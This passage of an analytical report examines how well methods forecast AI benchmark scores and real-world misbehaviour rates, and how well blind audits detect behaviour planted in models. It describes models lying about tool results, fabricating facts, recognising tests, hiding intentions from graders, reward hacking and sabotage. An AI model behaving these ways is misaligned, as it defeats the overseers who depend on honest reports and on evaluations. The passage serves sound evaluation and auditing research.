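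A forecaster doesn't have to rely on a trend alone if the new model already exists. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. Developers and leaderboards had published scores for only 23 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores.

BenchPress first converts percentage scores to a scale without upper or lower limits and standardises each benchmark. On that scale, its prediction for model m on benchmark b is

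$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

Here x̄ is the overall average, x̄ₘ is the model's average and x̄_b is the benchmark's. The last two terms allow for models that are better at some kinds of benchmark than others. BenchPress uses the known scores to estimate two numbers u for each model and two numbers v for each benchmark. Using more than two factors made predictions of hidden scores worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed the completed table and found that the main factor was general capability. The next factor separated coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics.

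BenchPress was tested on 27 models released between the launches of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress was fitted only to models released earlier, then predicted the new model's remaining scores from a few known ones. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

The evaluator has to run a new model on several benchmarks before BenchPress can make specific predictions about it, so the result does not show that anyone can forecast a model's performance before its developer has trained it. With only one known score, which is closer to forecasting an untrained model, the typical error was almost twice as large as with five.

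The improvement from one known score to ten is also partly an artefact, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a prediction with an error of zero. The models in their table have 31 known scores on average. For a model with 31, revealing ten makes ten of the errors zero, so the median is the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors. With five revealed, it is the eleventh smallest of 26, so the zeros also affect the figure of 4.83, though much less.

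Predictions with an error of five points are still useful for deciding which expensive benchmarks to run. Ground-truth scores can themselves differ by about that much, since the software used to run a benchmark can alone change a score by more than five points. But the error is too large to rank close competitors reliably. In a separate test with half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress put 92 per cent of pairs in the right order when the true scores were at least five points apart, and 84 per cent when smaller differences were included.

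The 27 models were later than their calibration sets, and many were presumably stronger. The test provides less evidence about models built with a new recipe, because reasoning models already existed when the test period began. Two other experiments suggest that a large change would make predictions less accurate. BenchPress predicted the newest third of the models less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third, and its errors grew when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed models with scores close to the target's.

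They also asked GPT-5.5 to make the predictions, giving it the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 without them. Some of the published scores may have been in GPT-5.5's training data, so anyone who uses a language model as a forecaster has to test it on outcomes more recent than that data.

### A forecast of the best score in January 2026

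Pimpale and colleagues attempted the other prediction task. In February 2025, they forecast how well the best language models at the start of 2026 would perform, before those models existed.

They compared six methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly, from either training compute or release date. The other four first predict a measure of general capability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

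To choose a method, they ran a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to past data as if the later results were still unknown. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points for frontier models, those that no earlier model (or, for compute, no smaller one) had beaten:

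| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They used the release date and the Elo rating, the second-best combination, because both are public for nearly all leading models. The backtest was a limited check on a forecast for the following January because there were few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months.

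The target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A language model works on them as an agent, inside a program that lets it run commands and edit files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems with a simple program and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54 per cent with their simple program and 87 per cent with the best available one.

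The best published score at that point was 80.9 per cent. A table of companies' self-reported results on the website There's An AI For That lists it for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI still gave it as the highest score in February 2026. The forecast of 87 per cent was therefore about 6 points too high. If we take 62.2 per cent as the last known value, a persistence forecast would have been 18.7 points too low, so the 87 per cent forecast had a skill of about 0.67. That is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, and the error is smaller than the typical error in the backtest, but it is only one case.

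Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it did not allow for reasoning models that use more computation while answering, but it was too high. The same table lists 87.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, about three months after the forecast date. The forecasters had also predicted that the best score would reach 90 per cent around March 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the top score on the evaluation site vals.ai was 97 per cent in September 2026, so the best score reached 90 per cent within the interval, which was almost two years wide.

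The forecast of 54 per cent is harder to score because it applies to one particular program. The closest comparison is probably the leaderboard described in Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), which uses the same small program for every language model. But that program differs from the one in the forecast, and the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much the choice of program can matter. Even one evaluator's scores may not be comparable over time. Epoch AI, for example, significantly upgraded its own program in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

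### When the ground truth is flawed

The comparison so far assumes that a SWE-bench Verified score measures how many of the problems a model can solve. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark and had used it to track and forecast dangerous capabilities, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons to doubt this assumption.

The first reason was faulty tests. A solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's hidden tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that language models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that this is about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. Some tests required an implementation detail that was missing from the problem description. These faults remained even though 93 professional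 developers had screened the problems before release.

The second reason was contamination, meaning that a model had seen the problems or their solutions in training. The leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 159 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and a similar benchmark, and found that closed models did significantly worse on problems that were probably not in their training data. Most of the solutions date from before 2023, and nearly all of the leading models were trained on data from 2024 or later.

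If a model could never pass the 82 faulty problems, it could score at most 83.6 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a curve that can rise to 100 per cent, so it would eventually overestimate such a model's score even if they forecast its ability accurately. Contamination can instead raise the score, because a model that remembers the original solution may pass even a faulty test.

A score of 80.9 per cent means that the model passed about 404 of the 500 problems. Of the 418 that were not faulty, it solved between 322 (77 per cent), if it passed all 82 faulty ones, and 404 (97 per cent), if it passed none of them. The high end is more plausible if the model had not memorised anything, since OpenAI found the faults among problems that models often failed. But the model may have remembered some of the 404 solutions, which could lower the estimate of its ability. So the forecast of the published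 score was 6 points too high, but we can't tell from that score whether the forecast overestimated or underestimated the models' real ability.

By September 2026 a score of 97 per cent was a clearer sign of trouble. A model with that score has passed 485 of the 500 problems, and unless someone had repaired the tests, at least 67 of those must be among the 82 faulty ones. A model could pass a few faulty problems by guessing the missing detail, but one that passes this many has probably either seen the solutions or become very good at guessing what the original programmers would have done.

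Switching to a newer benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's problems were broken. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports another audit, in which models had exploited leaked solutions and did substantially worse once the auditors removed those solutions.

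A forecaster can prepare for some of this by stating in advance which agent program and which version of the tests will decide the outcome, and by keeping a set of new problems private until the forecast date. The faults in SWE-bench Verified became known a month after the forecast date, when its problems had already been public for years.

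## Checking pre-release forecasts against behaviour in use

Usually only a model's developer can check a forecast of how often the model will invent facts or help with a crime in real use, because nobody else has the conversations. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check because most scores are public. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the main published check of forecasts about real use. It forecast how often new models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with real conversations.

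### How deployment simulation works

Their method is called deployment simulation. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is about to replace it. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
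4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have an automatic grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, apply them to the new replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. Freeze the forecast. After the release, run the same grader with the same instructions on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare.

The rate among the simulated replies is the proxy for the rate in real use. GPT-5.4 writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation leaves out how users react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

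Williams and colleagues applied the method to the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Including the GPT-5 data they started from, they analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The data did not include business accounts, conversations with attached files or the coding tool Codex, so the ground truth describes only part of OpenAI's traffic.

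They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as misstating what a tool returned. In one of these, calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1.

### What the forecasts had to beat

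OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation consists of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, warns that error rates on these prompts are not representative of ordinary use. For example, GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed reply to 21 per cent of the harassment prompts, but in real use a grader flagged harassment in only about 0.06 per cent of replies.

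To turn these scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to the three earlier models:

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

Here x is the share of Challenging Prompts that received a disallowed reply, and q is the rate in real use. A line with two coefficients fitted to only three points can be far off. GPT-5.4 gave no disallowed replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. The evaluation also covers only nine of the 20 categories.

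The other rival was the persistence baseline, which here is GPT-5.2's real rate in each category.

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses. The simulation would be more accurate than persistence, it would be more accurate than Challenging Prompts, and no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They scored the first two with a logarithmic loss,

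$$\text{loss} = -\left[\theta \log p + (1-\theta)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where p is the forecast and θ is the rate that the grader found in real use. A lower loss is better. This measure gives common behaviours much more weight. Missing by a factor of two costs a hundred times as much for a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 3 times. For most other comparisons they used the error factor, which is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller.

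### The forecast for GPT-5.4

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
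| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5 per cent. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the behaviour instead became three times as common, which made the forecast too low by a factor of 21.

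Overall, the simulation did not beat persistence. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the test did not support the first hypothesis (p = 0.66). Calculated from the published rates and averaged on a logarithmic scale, the typical error factor is 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for persistence, a skill of only about 0.05.

OpenAI's summaries are harder to interpret because they lack a persistence baseline. The company's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error factor of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, persistence also has a median error factor of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates, across 60 forecasts for three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of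 about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence. Both correlations are high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release.

The average loss depends heavily on a single category, fabricated facts. Without it, the simulation would have had a lower average loss than persistence. The two methods were therefore about equally accurate for this release, and either could have had the lower average loss with a different selection of categories.

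The simulation looks better where behaviour changed a lot. It beat persistence in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Persistence is bound to do badly in these categories, though, because they were chosen for their change in rate. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but nobody knows in advance where they will occur, so a developer can act only on the changes the simulation predicts. The simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. It was closer than persistence in four of these and further off in the other four.

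The forecasts were also single numbers without intervals, so nobody can measure their coverage. Intervals extending a factor of four either side of each forecast would have contained 19 of the 20 real rates, but that width was chosen with hindsight.

### The direction of change

In OpenAI's most prominent result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 per cent) for Challenging Prompts. These figures are for disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes them to the GPT-5.4 study, but they combine three releases, and the forecasts for two of those releases were made in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in 4 of 4 cases and Challenging Prompts in 2 of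 4.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. All the models scored perfectly on the extremism prompts, so the evaluation predicted no change, which counted as wrong. In the ten cases where the evaluation did predict a direction, it was right seven times and the simulation was right nine times. The ties are still a weakness, because an evaluation that every model passes can't predict a change. But the simulation's successes on extremism rest on very little data. It predicted that the rate would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, a difference of one reply in 200,000.

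When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9. Neither is clearly better than chance, though errors about small changes matter less.

The simulation predicts the direction of a change better than it predicts rates, partly because the direction comes from comparing two simulated rates, one for the old model and one for the new. If the simulation underestimates both rates by half, the predicted direction is still right. For harassment, hate and similar content, a developer can therefore trust a predicted increase more than the predicted rate.

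The simulation's forecasts were correct for 84 per cent of the large changes when the deceptive behaviours are included. All of this evidence comes from three successive releases by one developer. The categories within a release are not independent either, because a fault in the simulation can affect many of them at once.

### How blind was the forecast?

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecast on 6 March 2026, possibly a day after the release, although they describe it as before the release. The system card is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which was due to start seven days after the release, began on 12 March. The possible delay hardly matters, because they had not yet looked at any results.

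The team made a more important change on 20 April, over six weeks after the release, when they registered new forecasts using a more realistic simulation. They kept the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses and scoring rule, and nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The table above shows these later forecasts, which came too late to inform the release.

After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes in the rival forecasts. There was a programming error in the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. An earlier version of the paper by Williams and colleagues also lists how often the simulation won at each stage:

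| Stage | Wins against persistence | p | Wins against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecast of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the rivals | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The last p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. They deserve credit for publishing all three stages, since the middle one alone would have looked much better.

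OpenAI also published a forecast for the 11 kinds of disallowed content in the system card itself, which records what the company believed when it released the model. OpenAI predicted that eight of the 11 would become less common, and concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. Judged by the real rates that Williams and colleagues later published, it was right about the direction of change for only four of the 11. For example, OpenAI put encouragement of emotional reliance at about 16 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and predicted about 10 for GPT-5.4. In the later measurements, the rate rose from 13 to 32.

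OpenAI also expected real rates to be lower than the card's forecasts, because other safeguards would stop some of the disallowed replies. The real rates were higher in 10 of the 11 categories. Some of the gap may come from changes in how OpenAI measured the rates. For example, the rate for sexual content from GPT-5.2 is 59.5 per 100,000 in the card and 88.7 in the paper. Several other categories contain so few cases that the direction of the gap could easily be due to chance. Even so, the pilot forecast gave little useful warning.

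### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' prompts change after the release, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued real GPT-5.4 conversations. If r(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) is its real rate, then

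$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right measures the change in prompts, because the model and the simulated environment are the same in both simulations. The second measures the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment.

For calculator hacking, the left side is 1.7/35.2, or about 1/21. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, none of their forecasts would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The change in prompts can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must explain a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8.

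The two errors can also cancel. If the environment halves the simulated rate of some behaviour and the old prompts double it, the forecast will be right by luck. Making the environment more realistic would then make the forecast worse, even though the method had improved.

A developer can measure some of the mismatch between simulated and real rates before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations. For GPT-5.2, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same method would move the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing from 12.0 to 8.0, away from the real rate of 11.4, so the mismatch evidently varies from one model to the next.

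Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch arose because the software that generated the simulated replies differed from the software that serves users. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the largest errors came from an engineering problem and should shrink. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which appeared three days after the updated forecast, still calls the method experimental and says some of its estimates are significantly biased.

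The real rates also change over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as changes to the model's standing instructions. The ground truth for GPT-5.4 covers only two weeks in March, so a forecast that was right for those weeks could be wrong for April. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent conversations rather than from a long period, which might reduce the error from changing prompts.

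### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, any of which may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when the simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions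 of network services.

A forecast can be inaccurate even when the sessions seem realistic, because rare misbehaviour may depend on small details that the judge overlooks. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 was simulated on its own coding sessions, and the rates of misalignment were similar to the real ones. This shows that the environment was fairly realistic, but it does not test a forecast for a new model.

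OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the company reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This forecast needs the same check against later behaviour.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast for 20 known categories doesn't cover behaviours that nobody has thought of. To find those, Williams and colleagues rely on the automatic search in step 3. When they applied it retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have discovered this behaviour before the release. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

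The third hypothesis concerned new behaviours in GPT-5.4. A search of about 700,000 real conversations found none, as the team had predicted. The threshold of about 3 in 100,000 assumes that the search always finds any behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. A behaviour at that rate should occur about 20 times on average and would be very unlikely to occur fewer than ten times. But if the search can miss a behaviour that occurs 50 times, finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no new behaviour exceeded the threshold.

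The method is likely to miss rare behaviours. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI reports a practical limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments and still uses adversarial tests for rarer dangers. Past conversations also can't show how a model will behave in settings that did not exist when those conversations took place.

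### Does the model recognise the test?

A language model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Deployment simulation should reduce the problem because its prompts come from real users.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

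| Measure | Conventional tests | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| States that its alignment is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.8–76% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.12% |

The conventional tests included coding and mathematics benchmarks and tests of scheming, and many were easy to recognise as tests from their format, such as an exam question. Some real conversations also looked like tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. One commenter on the forum post suggests that tool errors also make a model suspect it is being tested, and that this may explain why test awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use.

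This is good evidence that simulated traffic looks like real traffic to the model. But the test was slightly easier than a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations whose earlier replies came from its predecessor, and it might detect the difference in style.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether such researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats.

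Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models rewrite the last reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. The paper and their blog post both report the results, but they cover different sets of models, which accounts for the different error figures:

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 |
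| Average error factor, recent ChatGPT data | 1.75 | Not given |
| Average error factor, WildChat | 2.44 | Not given |
| WildChat, misalignment only, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| WildChat, misalignment only, grader does not see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The last row matters for outsiders, who usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without that reasoning, the estimates were only somewhat worse on average, but in the blog post's analysis the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

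An average error factor of 2.44 is surprisingly low for estimates based on conversations that are two to three years old. Individual estimates can be much further off. In the blog post, 95 per cent were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat was also only moderately useful for comparing models. In the paper, estimates based on it correctly showed which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Still, an outside auditor who doesn't know the previous model's real rates can't use persistence, so even a rough estimate is an improvement.

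WildChat works worst for agentic behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories that seemed most related to agents, including lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. The exact multiple is doubtful, because these six are among the eight misalignment categories, for which the average error factor was 3.6. The two figures presumably use different kinds of average. Still, it makes sense that short chats from 2023 are a poor guide to how agents behave. The ground truth came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex, so nobody has yet tested public chats against the behaviour of full coding agents.

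### Agreement with another evaluation

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They generated replies to 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these eleven models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

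Neither ranking was checked against how the models behaved in use. Their close agreement therefore does not validate either proxy, since two proxies with the same flaw can also agree.

The agreement is also odd, because WildChat contains mostly short, ordinary chats while Petri tests for dangers such as a model undermining human oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary failures may predict serious ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures such as invented facts and excessive compliance. In the second case, neither ranking is much evidence about serious misbehaviour. If newer models do better on both evaluations, improvement over time would also produce similar rankings.

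They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 also comes from OpenAI. A judge from a different developer would have been a better test.

### The same grader on both sides

The comparison with real use has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues use the same automatic grader to produce both the forecast and the "real rate", which is the share of real replies that the grader flags. Suppose a new model lies in 40 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches half of these and wrongly flags 5 honest replies. It then reports a rate of 25 per 100,000. If the simulated replies resemble the real ones, it reports 25 for them too. The forecast appears perfect, even though the model lies 60 per cent more often than predicted.

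The test therefore checks whether the simulation produces the right mixture of replies, but not whether the grader judges them correctly. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had previously validated, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

OpenAI has found grading mistakes of this kind. In the Challenging Prompts results for GPT-5.5, the score for hate fell because users had asked the model to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows. The GPT-5.5 system card also warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause the grader to flag fabricated facts where there are none, and that this may affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. When grading errors differ between models, a developer comparing them can mistake the difference for a change in behaviour.

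The most worrying case is a model that hides its intentions, because several categories depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, the grader counts a false statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. If a future model lied just as often but stopped revealing this in its reasoning, the grader would find fewer lies in both the simulation and real use. The forecast would still match the measured rate, and the model would appear more honest than before.

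Checking the grader by reading a random sample of real replies takes a lot of work because the behaviours are so rare. If the grader misses 20 lies in every 100,000 replies, a reader has to read about 5,000 replies to find one of them, and may not recognise it as a lie without seeing the model's reasoning. Testing the grader on misbehaviour that researchers have planted takes less work, because they know in advance what it should find.

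## Testing an evaluation on behaviour that was planted

Researchers can measure what an evaluation misses by planting a behaviour in a language model and checking whether the evaluation finds it. One team trains a model to do something harmful, such as inserting errors into one company's code. It then gives the model to a second team, or to an automated evaluation, without saying what it planted. The first team reveals the planted behaviour after the second team reports its findings. Pseudoproxy experiments use the same idea, with a simulated past instead of a planted behaviour.

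The first team should also include models in which it has planted nothing. Otherwise an investigator who declared every model dangerous would get a perfect score.

### Sensitivity, specificity and rare behaviour

The *sensitivity* of an evaluation is the percentage of models with the behaviour that are flagged. Its *specificity* is the percentage of models without the behaviour that are not flagged. Even if both are high, most flags can be false alarms when the behaviour is rare.

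Suppose one language model in 100 secretly favours a foreign government, and an evaluation has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. Among 1,000 models, it flags 9 of the 10 disloyal ones. It also flags 5 per cent of the 990 clean ones, or about 50, so only 9 of the 59 or so alarms are real. If p is the share of models with the behaviour, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

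which is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent.

The evaluation is still useful. It reduces 1,000 models to about 59 that need a closer look, and the chance that an unflagged model is disloyal is only about 0.1 per cent. Improving the sensitivity would hardly reduce the proportion of alarms that are false. Even with 100 per cent sensitivity, only 17 per cent of alarms would be real, whereas raising the specificity to 99.5 per cent would make 65 per cent of them real. To be 95 per cent confident of a specificity that high, researchers would need to test about 600 clean models with no false alarms, far more than any of the tests below used.

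The share of alarms that are real in an experiment is also a poor estimate of the share in practice. If half of the 1,000 models were disloyal, 95 per cent of the same evaluation's alarms would be real. Anyone who uses an evaluation therefore needs its sensitivity and specificity separately, along with an estimate of how common the behaviour is.

### Blind audits

In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted. Three teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

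Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams investigated the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other behaviours. The exercise included no models without a planted behaviour, so it could not measure how often investigators wrongly flag such models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three harmless models in a similar exercise, and the investigators at first wrongly flagged all three.

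Human investigators can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used AI agents instead, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. These figures may be too high, because the researchers also used this exercise while developing the agents. A second agent, which looked for any worrying behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many conversations it produced.

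*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two benign versions. Anthropic's Petri tool generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who normally does this work had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly, with more than 97 per cent confidence for the saboteurs. For each benign model, the researcher put the chance of sabotage above zero but below 50 per cent.

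Used alone, Petri revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two contained clear examples of sabotage, but these did not affect the average scores or the overall summary. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in minor ways more often than the released Claude, and this obscured the serious cases. The researcher found the serious cases by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

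Five models are too few to establish an error rate. By the formula used earlier for coverage, finding all three saboteurs is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 37 per cent, and clearing both benign models is consistent with a specificity as low as 22 per cent.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench covers many more behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 in copies of one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gives 56 models. They trained each model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it, then used one of two further kinds of training to teach the model not to admit to it.

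An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool, which had another language model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

These averages hide large differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries of Petri's conversations, it found the concern for animal welfare 37 times and the habit of agreeing 41 times. The summaries pointed the agent towards the habit of agreeing but distracted it from the concern for animal welfare, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent.

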